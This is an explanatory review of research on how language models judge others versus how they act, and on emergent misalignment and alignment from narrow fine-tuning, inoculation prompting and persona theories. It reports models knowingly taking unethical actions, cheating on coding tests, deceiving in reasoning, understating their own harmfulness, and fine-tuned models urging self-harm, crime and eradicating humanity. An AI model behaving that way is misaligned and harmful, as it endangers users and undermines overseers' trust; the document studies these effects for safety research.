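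This explanation is incomplete, because a mistake about probability need not be unjust. The models judged Person X just as harshly for similar claims about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, which people condemned less. Many people who aren't construction workers have poured concrete, so certainty is a less plausible defence there, though nobody asked the models for those estimates. A fairer test would have Person X guess that the man is the doctor before hearing about any surgery. Both models made that guess themselves, with median probabilities of about 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude.

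In the study, the models could also give Person X up to 30 cents in imaginary money. Claude gave nothing whenever Person X had favoured the man and 15 cents whenever Person X had called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents either way. Both models had condemned Person X for favouring the man, but only Claude's condemnation predicted how it divided the money.

### What larger models say they would do

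Models' stated decisions usually agree with their stated principles. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The study asked the models whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

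In every model, the median share of answers that called reporting right was above 90%. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was someone close to them. When a best friend had broken into a house, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people wouldn't do it. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people.

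This agreement is weak evidence that the models would act on their principles. Answering "yes" has no consequences for the model, and the paper classes the answer as an intention. High agreement is also likely when nearly every answer is "yes". Two unrelated sets of answers that were each 90% "yes" would agree 82% of the time by chance.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* asked people and models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, one with a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use and one without. In a related set of stories, people and models had given almost the same average rating for a patient's responsibility for such behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). Yet 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the history, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from other models. Most models chose at random between the patients.

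The models' fairness ratings predicted their choices, but their responsibility ratings didn't. The models rated it unfair to decide by the patient's behaviour (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people), and they didn't decide that way. When a reasoning model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and set it aside in the name of fairness. Turning reasoning on raised the responsibility ratings in five of seven model families but didn't bring their allocations closer to people's.

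One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the history. Another was Claude Haiku without reasoning, which always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of runs about hip replacements. Smoking complicates recovery from that operation, which may have given the model a medical reason for this preference.

### Which verdicts help predict conduct

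A small open model's judgment of others is at best a rough predictor of what it does itself. In Reblitz-Richardson's four main groups of scenarios, OLMo-3 had no stable verdict in 74 of 208, so its judgment could not predict its choice. In another 74, its verdict was stable but its own choice varied between runs, and it chose the violation in at most 85% of runs in each scenario. In screened scenarios where it had a stable verdict against the violation, it still chose the violation in 38% of runs. A single run of the hospital story could therefore have made the same model look either honest or hypocritical.

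Evidence on larger models is more limited, because Reblitz-Richardson tested nothing above 21 billion parameters. The paper cites a 2025 report by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which frontier models recognised in their reasoning that an action was unethical and took it anyway. This shows that a larger model can judge correctly and still act badly, but not how often that happens. The paper also describes another 2025 study, in which nine models judged dilemmas in the third person and faced the same dilemmas as agents that could act through software tools. The two choices differed in 47.6% of the 351 pairs collected across all nine models. Each choice came from a single run, so some of those differences were probably due to chance.

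To predict what a model will choose, a question also has to be about the choice itself. Responsibility ratings didn't predict who got the kidney, and the contempt GPT-4o expressed for Person X didn't affect how much it paid. The questions about the chairman story cover only intention and blame, so a model's answers are a poor basis for predicting whether it would start the program in the chairman's place. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask the model whether the chairman *should* start the program, then put it in his position in a new conversation, with the same options and the same opportunity to reason. An otherwise identical version in which the program brings no extra profit would show how much the money matters.

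## Does fine-tuning on bad conduct change a model more than fine-tuning on good conduct?

The experiments so far don't settle this. Training on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad conduct can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. But training on good conduct also has effects that spread, and in one experiment it cut unsafe answers by more than 50 percentage points. Experiments on bad and good conduct usually start from different models and use different tests, so a bigger number for one doesn't mean a stronger effect.

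This question extends the idea of negativity bias to a model's learned behaviour rather than its judgments of people. If bad examples have more influence, one bad example should change a model's behaviour more than an equally strong good example does.

### Insecure code

Narrow fine-tuning is further training on examples of one kind. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

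In the best-known result, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Two comparison models, one trained on secure code and the other on exchanges in which the user asked for the insecure code, showed no such change, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

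The effect does not require code either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

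The test could hardly have shown any benefit from fine-tuning on correct answers, because it counts malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and an ordinary GPT-4o gives almost none. This contrast is therefore weaker evidence of an asymmetry than it appears.

### How far the rate varies

Emergent misalignment is strong in some models and almost absent in others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two were the only open instruction-tuned models they tested with more than 200 billion parameters.

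Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and abusive content, and left out test items from the same field as the training data. If $r_0$ is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_1$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes have possible explanations other than character. The fine-tuning method altered only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, and Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence.

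The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the training data. On Betley's eight questions, models averaged 0% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 18% after training on incorrect financial advice. A researcher who tested these models using only the original insecure-code data and questions would have concluded that the phenomenon didn't exist.

### Training on good conduct

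Emergent alignment is the opposite effect, in which narrow fine-tuning on good conduct makes a model behave better more broadly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a "helpful-only" version of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They had trained this version to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

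They then trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests of one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising unsafe ones according to a constitution, a list of ten principles. Three of the four constitutions represented consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an agent that serves human goals and sets none of its own. Combining the two kinds of request with the four constitutions produced eight narrow models.

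All eight narrow models gave far fewer unsafe answers than the original model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that also covers topics such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. The smallest drop was about 56 percentage points, for the model that used the fourth constitution and the harassment examples. Since the original answered unsafely more than 90% of the time, that model must still have done so between about 34% and 44% of the time. The narrow models also improved on a category that Del Pinal and colleagues had removed from their training data, which was weapons for the harassment models and misinformation for the others.

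Learning to refuse could explain much of this improvement. HarmBench counts a refusal as safe, so a model that had learned to turn down anything suspicious would score well without becoming better more broadly. A second test, which asked the models whether they would endorse statements about ethics, suggests that they learned more than refusal. After training with the consequentialist constitution, models endorsed utilitarian statements more and deontological ones less, while those trained with the deontological constitution did the reverse. But this test measured agreement with statements rather than conduct, and the models trained to be subordinate matched their expected profile less well.

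A small student project, best treated as preliminary, trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 6,000 bioethics questions with answers that GPT-4o had written according to four standard principles of medical ethics. It then tested the model on 50 environmental policy questions. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's alignment rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. An earlier attempt with 600 examples failed.

The gain from bioethics training may have little to do with ethics. The fine-tuned model's answers were also more coherent, and the students thought it had mainly become better at following the questions. When they trained the same model on its own answers to everyday requests, its alignment score on a different set of questions rose by about 11 points, more than twice the bioethics gain.

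OpenAI has stronger evidence that good conduct generalises. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the better of the model's own answers. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points.

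Two checks with a related model, trained on good conduct in many fields, help rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the conversations alone were not responsible. The model also refused more often on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

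### How quickly a misaligned model recovers

After misaligning GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it further on secure code. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that 120 examples were enough to bring misaligned answers down to 0%. If bad conduct affected a model much more strongly than good conduct, the misalignment should have been hard to undo.

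The original insecure dataset had 6,000 examples, but fewer might have been enough to cause the misalignment, so the dataset's size doesn't show that good examples are 50 times as powerful. Checking models at intervals during training, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, would give a fair estimate of how many examples it takes to misalign a model. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models that reliably became misaligned, showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples, although by then it had learned at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The misalignment appeared later in the same pass through the data.

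The recovery also provides little evidence of how far good examples could move a model beyond its starting point. GPT-4o had already been trained extensively to behave well, and the secure code may only have restored that behaviour. It brought the model back to roughly where it started.

The speed of recovery may depend partly on a superficial feature, the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned even during the second round of risky advice. A small amount of safe advice seemed to have made the model highly resistant to becoming misaligned again.

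Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. The evidence is clearest that the model lost its resistance to the second round. How much the first recovery slowed is less clear, since they still describe a trend of realignment in the length-matched data.

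Length could matter for at least two reasons. Forty long answers contain more text to learn from than forty short ones, so the two rounds of training were unequal. Long answers may also have taught the model a style that carried over to the test questions regardless of the advice they contained. OpenAI's secure and insecure code answered the same programming requests, so the two sets probably differed less in length than Rao and colleagues' answers did, but ruling out an effect of length would require repeating the experiment with length-matched code. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, so their result doesn't show that length explains the recovery of GPT-4o.

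### Little room to improve

An assistant that already behaves well in 98% of cases can improve by at most two points but can get worse by 98. A helpful-only model that behaves badly in more than 90% of cases can improve by more than 90 points but can get worse by fewer than 10. The 20% from Betley's experiment and the 56 points from Del Pinal's therefore can't be compared directly.

Suppose an assistant gives bad answers 2% of the time. Bad training raises this to 20%, and good training lowers it to 1%. (These numbers are invented.) There are several reasonable ways to measure the two changes:

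| Measure | Bad training | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 18 | 1 |
| Share of the available room | 18% | 50% |
| Change in log-odds | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Fine-tuning on bad conduct had the larger effect in percentage points and log-odds, but fine-tuning on good conduct produced a larger share of the change possible in its direction. Anyone claiming that bad examples have a stronger effect has to specify the measure, and a result that holds on only one measure is weak when the model starts this close to the limit.

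The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues show the same problem in real data. These are four of the evaluations outside health, with higher scores being better:

| Evaluation | Ordinary training | With rewards for good conduct in health | Share of room gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |
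| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |

(The last column follows from the other two. The difference on general misalignment was not statistically significant.)

The largest gain, 26 points, came on the test with the most room for improvement. On alignment questions, the gain was 4.3 points out of a possible 6.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.46 on alignment questions and by 0.36 on general misalignment, about ten times the gains from training on good conduct in health. The field of training and the evaluations were the same, so this looks like the asymmetry in question, but the bad advice came as examples to imitate and the good conduct was trained through rewards. The model trained on bad advice also had not yet had the reinforcement learning that the other comparison started from.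 In addition, scores were already too high for a gain as large as these drops on either test.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned worsened more when trained on insecure code (the correlation between initial alignment and the change was −0.60). Some of this is probably arithmetic. If every model ended up at the same level, those that started higher would have fallen further.

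The studies differ in their tests as well as their starting points. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly test whether a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, while Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether it gives safe answers to harmful requests. A model can change on one test and not on the other. When Rao and colleagues also tested their misaligned model on a benchmark of harmful requests, it showed no strong sign of misalignment.

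### Good and bad examples of unequal strength

A model learns little from an example that it would have produced anyway. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers that Wang and colleagues used to train GPT-4o, so training on them required hardly any change. It also wrote the incorrect answers, but only because the researchers instructed it to, so giving such answers without instructions was a large change from its normal behaviour. For the helpful-only Mistral model, the safe answers were unusual.

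One way to measure this is the average surprise of an answer to the starting model,

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the request and the earlier tokens. If good answers have an average surprise of 0.5 and bad ones 2, the bad examples give the model more to learn, and a larger effect wouldn't show that badness was the reason.

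For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and its average shift was close to zero. Because the prompts and training settings were the same, this is some evidence for an asymmetry. But the good answers may have resembled what the models already wrote. Improvements in behaviours that were rare to begin with also barely change the score. Eliminating a behaviour that occurred 2% of the time gives a score of only −0.02. Deception started at between 46% and 70%, so the good answers had room to reduce it. Even so, halving it from 50% would lower the average score over eight behaviours by only about 0.06.

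Fine-tuning on good answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, collected the most upvoted and the most downvoted human answers to the same chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Perhaps training on text unlike the model's own weakened some of its earlier safety training, whatever the quality of the answers. If so, the difference in misalignment between the two sets is a better measure of the effect of badness than the total change after training on bad answers.

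Conduct that is good in one context can be bad in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models only on behaviour that was appropriate in its context, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On the gender equality tests, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. An experiment that counts every such example as good conduct would underestimate the effect of good conduct.

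### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would start with a model that behaves badly in about half of the test cases, so that its rate of bad behavior could rise or fall by the same amount. The experimenter would write a good, a bad and a neutral answer to each of several thousand requests from one field. Human judges would confirm that the good and bad answers were equally far from neutral. All three answers would have similar lengths, and the starting model would be equally likely to produce the good and bad ones.

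Three copies of the model would then train on the three sets with the same settings, and the experimenter would test each copy at intervals. Several repeats with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The tests would come from other fields and include both harmless questions and harmful requests. If $L$ is the log-odds of a bad answer, the asymmetry is

$$A = (L_{\text{bad}} - L_{\text{neutral}}) - (L_{\text{neutral}} - L_{\text{good}}).$$

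A positive $A$ means the bad examples changed the model more than the good ones did. For example, if the rates of bad answers were 80%, 50% and 30% after bad, neutral and good training, $A$ would be about 0.54. Comparing against the neutral copy excludes changes that any fine-tuning on these requests would cause, such as those Zhang and colleagues may have seen.

None of the fine-tuning studies above meets all these conditions. The closest match is a pretraining study. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training text. One model's documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and another's showed them behaving badly. The two sets of documents were almost equal in size, each about 1% of the training text. A model trained without either set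 chose the bad option in 45% of the main test questions, which left plenty of room for change in either direction.

| Test questions | No added documents | AIs behaving badly | AIs behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenarios as the documents | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Other scenarios | 40% | 40% | 6% |

Here the good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones. $A$ is about −1.9 for the first row if we treat the model without added documents as neutral.

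This is still not a fair test of the influence of good and bad examples, because the ordinary training text already contained many stories and articles about dangerous AI. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most of the text about AI instead of adding documents, the rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. The added bad documents therefore partly repeated what the model had already learned, while the good ones were newer to it. The documents also described what AI systems do, whereas fine-tuning examples show the model how to answer. Still, the result shows that bad material isn't always the stronger influence, even when the amounts are equal and the model's behavior could have become better or worse.

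## Do judgments of other people explain how a model learns from its own training?

Judgments of other people might explain how a model learns from its own training, but much of the argument for this is analogy. Experiments show that a model can learn different things from the same bad act when the prompt gives a different reason for it. These results fit the idea that training works like evidence about the model's own character, but simpler explanations fit most of them too. There is much less evidence that models give bad acts extra weight when they judge people, or that doing so would affect their training.

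The argument runs as follows:

1. Models treat a bad act as more revealing of character than an equally strong good act.
2. Training a model on an act works like evidence about the model's own character.
3. Bad examples should therefore change a model's behaviour more broadly than good examples do.

The claim about judgment is extrapolated from people, who give bad acts more weight when they judge honesty. In the closest test on a language model, by Malberg and colleagues, GPT-4o weighted good and bad traits almost equally. The claim about training has some experimental support. Researchers can check the conclusion directly. In the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, the good documents had the larger effect.

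Even if both premises are true, the asymmetry would show up in how many examples it takes to change a model, and a comparison of fully trained models could miss it. Suppose, as in the invented example of a harmful and a helpful act, that a bad act is 30 times as likely from someone of bad character as from someone of good character, and that a good act is 1.5 times as likely from someone of good character as from someone of bad character. Two bad examples would then lower the probability that an assistant is good from 99% to below 50%, but raising it from 1% to above 50% would take 12 good examples. Fine-tuning uses hundreds or thousands of examples, so training on either kind would leave the assistant's character nearly certain.

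Real models also change far more slowly than this. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples of insecure code. A sensible observer would also learn little from the thousandth example of the same fault, but the difference is still a reason not to take the comparison with evidence too literally.

Good conduct can also be informative about an assistant's character. Almost any assistant will answer a question about cooking, but one with no scruples would not refuse to help with harassment. The safe answers that Del Pinal and colleagues used in training may therefore have been quite informative, which would help explain why 500 of them had such a broad effect.

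### Learning without an inference

A weight update need not be an inference about character. In ordinary fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the example answer becomes more probable, and nothing in the calculation refers to character. If one small training step of size $\eta$ uses the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, its effect on another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ is approximately

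$$\Delta \ln p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla \ln p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \ln p(y \mid x).$$

Each gradient ($\nabla$) lists how strongly every weight in the model affects the log-probability of that answer. The product is large and positive when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way.

This is compatible with the argument about character. If a model uses the same weights to write sabotaged code and threats because both suit a malicious character, then training on the code will also make threats more likely, and the result will look like an inference. But the code and the threats could also share weights because they have a similar topic or format, in which case the effect of training would spread to other answers with similar topics or formats.

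The simplicity of the rule a model learns could also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one field. "Give bad answers" may be an easier rule to learn than "give bad answers about medicine".

### When the user asks for insecure code

The best-known evidence for the claim about training comes from a comparison model in Betley's study. The model was trained on essentially the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but it stayed aligned because the users in its examples had requested that code for an educational purpose.

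This result is expected if training works like evidence. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would slip an unrequested flaw into 1% of programs and a malicious one into 50%. Each such flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for a flawed program, both assistants might supply one 95% of the time, so the flaw is no evidence of which assistant wrote it.

But the request also changes how much there is to learn. With the standard softmax (at a temperature of 1), a training step pushes up the score of the example's next token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If a flawed token has a probability of 0.01 without the request and 0.95 with it, $1 - p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.05, which makes the push about 20 times smaller. The requested code would therefore change the model less even if character played no role.

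### Inoculation prompting

Two groups turned this comparison into a technique. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short system prompt describing the unwanted trait to the training examples, then tested the model without it. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent, so they had learned the narrow habit without most of the broader misalignment.

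The content of the prompt mattered. A prompt about a "special trait" of making subtle coding errors also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

Unlike a teacher's request, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives no innocent reason for insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that it instead accounts for the malice in the training examples. The examples come from a character the prompt already describes as evil, so they are little evidence of how the model should behave without that description.

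They also suggest that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Since speaking Spanish isn't a moral failing, inoculation can't depend on excusing bad conduct.

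The other group's results also fit the surprise explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting* (the two papers share a main title), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Models learned less of the unwanted behaviour in four settings. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training reduced this learning more.

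An experiment with two invented names comes closest to separating the explanations. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capital letters after "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Adding "You are Bob." to the training prompts reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, although the corresponding effect for Alice was weaker. "You are Bob." contains no request for Spanish and no reason to use it, so the reduction came from what the model had learned to expect of Bob. The result still doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Bob is also a character.

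Inoculation leaves some of the misalignment in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and found misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that a system prompt about writing code could bring the misalignment back. They quote that prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another, and the result would be very surprising only with the second wording. If the training prompt had completely removed the evidence of bad character, neither wording should have had this effect. The models seem to have learned to behave badly in some contexts that the usual tests did not include.

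Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with examples that weren't immoral, by training on unpopular tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Perhaps a model associates unpopular tastes with people who enjoy provoking others, or unusual answers of any kind weaken its earlier training. The "malicious, evil" prompt reduced this misalignment too, which is odd if the only problem was that the answers were unusual, because the prompt doesn't mention taste.

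### A character behind the answers

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a mechanism for this kind of learning. On their view, called the persona selection hypothesis here, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what an example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the notation of probability,

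$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c),$$

where $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer.

They compare inoculation to casting a child as a bully in a school play. Praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to bully. Praise for the performance teaches acting instead, even though the child's behaviour may look much the same in both cases.

Some of the best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from experiments unrelated to morality. After training on archaic names for birds, a model also stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were answering in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also cite Wang and colleagues,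 who found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text.

The hypothesis may be too flexible. A commenter on a forum version of the post *the persona selection model* objected that the hypothesis could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed well-meaning would also have matched a familiar character. The commenter wanted predictions made in advance.

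A co-author of the post replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them include an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. He also argued that the relevant comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so malice only has to become more likely than it was.

An example with invented numbers shows that both of them have a point. Suppose that 90% of programmers are competent and leave a serious hole in 2% of their programs, 9% are careless and leave one in 50%, and 1% are malicious and leave one in 90%. After one program with a hole, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises from 1% to 12.5%, but carelessness is still five times as likely as malice. The hypothesis therefore predicts more malice after fine-tuning, but how much more depends on rates that the post doesn't measure.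 A researcher could have the model estimate these rates before training it, which would give the commenter the advance prediction they wanted.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete an account the hypothesis gives. They discuss a case resembling the no-bias, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, and then answered "No". They suggest that the model was trying to portray an Assistant about whom it had contradictory beliefs. That is possible, but a habit of answering "no" would also explain the behaviour, without assuming that the model was portraying a character.

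### Distance from the training data

The most direct challenge comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which argues that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and that researchers can predict before fine-tuning where it will appear.

They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they recorded the activations of the model that they were about to fine-tune. (They call it the base model, but it had already been through ordinary post-training.) They then measured how far these activations were from the average for the training prompts:

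$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is the training average. After fine-tuning, another model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07.

That figure probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation. If single prompts vary independently around the trend, a correlation of only about −0.2 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. They also show the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appears in many layers.

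Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support at the level of individual questions. They used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. But their method could use any property of a question, and didn't measure how far the question was from the training data.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with two ways of getting a model to act evil without changing its weights. One was a system prompt, and the other was eight harmful answers placed before the question. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness, this time on unfiltered prompts.

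| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment differs from a change of persona. But the evil prompt's average of −0.08 combines large effects in opposite directions, and in Olmo the prompt produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning did. An instruction to be evil everywhere is also an imperfect proxy for the persona selection hypothesis, which allows for other kinds of character too. Someone who sabotages code, for example, might well behave worst in situations that resemble programming.

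Other results in the paper are harder to reconcile with a single evil character. When Li and colleagues rewrote the requests for advice in the training data as programming tasks with the same content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. For each type of training data, they also extracted the direction in Olmo's activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. The direction for bad medical advice was similar to the one for risky financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

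Adding a random word fragment or two to the end of a question could also change how harmful the answers were, often by more than half the scale. A stable character shouldn't be so sensitive to meaningless text. Distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these changes either. Li and colleagues could predict them only with a direction they fitted to the misaligned model's own scores, so that direction isn't available before fine-tuning.

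Distance also doesn't explain why training on bad answers makes a model behave worse, which is the most important question. In the main analysis, distance depends only on the prompts, and the secure and insecure code in Betley's experiment answered the same programming requests. The distances would therefore be the same for both datasets, yet only the insecure code caused misalignment. Some property of the answers must explain that difference, though distance can still help predict where a model will behave badly after training on bad answers.

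A prompt about malice may help to inoculate a model by moving the training examples away from ordinary questions in the model's activations, so that less of what it learns carries over to those questions. The placebo prompt also changed the training examples but didn't protect the model, so adding text isn't enough by itself. Measuring the distance between the examples and ordinary questions under each prompt would show whether mentioning malice moves the examples further than the placebo does.

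### How fine-tuned models describe themselves

If training on bad conduct changes a model's picture of its own character, its self-descriptions should change too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. They scored the most harmful of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, and separately asked the models to describe themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful.

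Both scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to zero before any fine-tuning. These are the averages for the three models:

| Latest training | Measured harm | Self-assessed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers afterwards | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code afterwards | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, self-assessed harm and measured harm had a correlation of 0.79. But after training on the correct trivia answers, self-assessed harm fell much more than measured harm. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller models, whose self-descriptions made them seem safer than they were.

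Vaugrante and colleagues interpret the correlation as self-awareness, though they allow that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection. This doesn't matter much for the argument about character, because a model portraying a malicious character would describe itself as malicious whether or not it could introspect.

In a second study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad conduct. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. These models also answered 87% to 93% of the test questions harmfully, counting only the most harmful of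 ten answers to each question. The paper calls this pattern a coherent persona.

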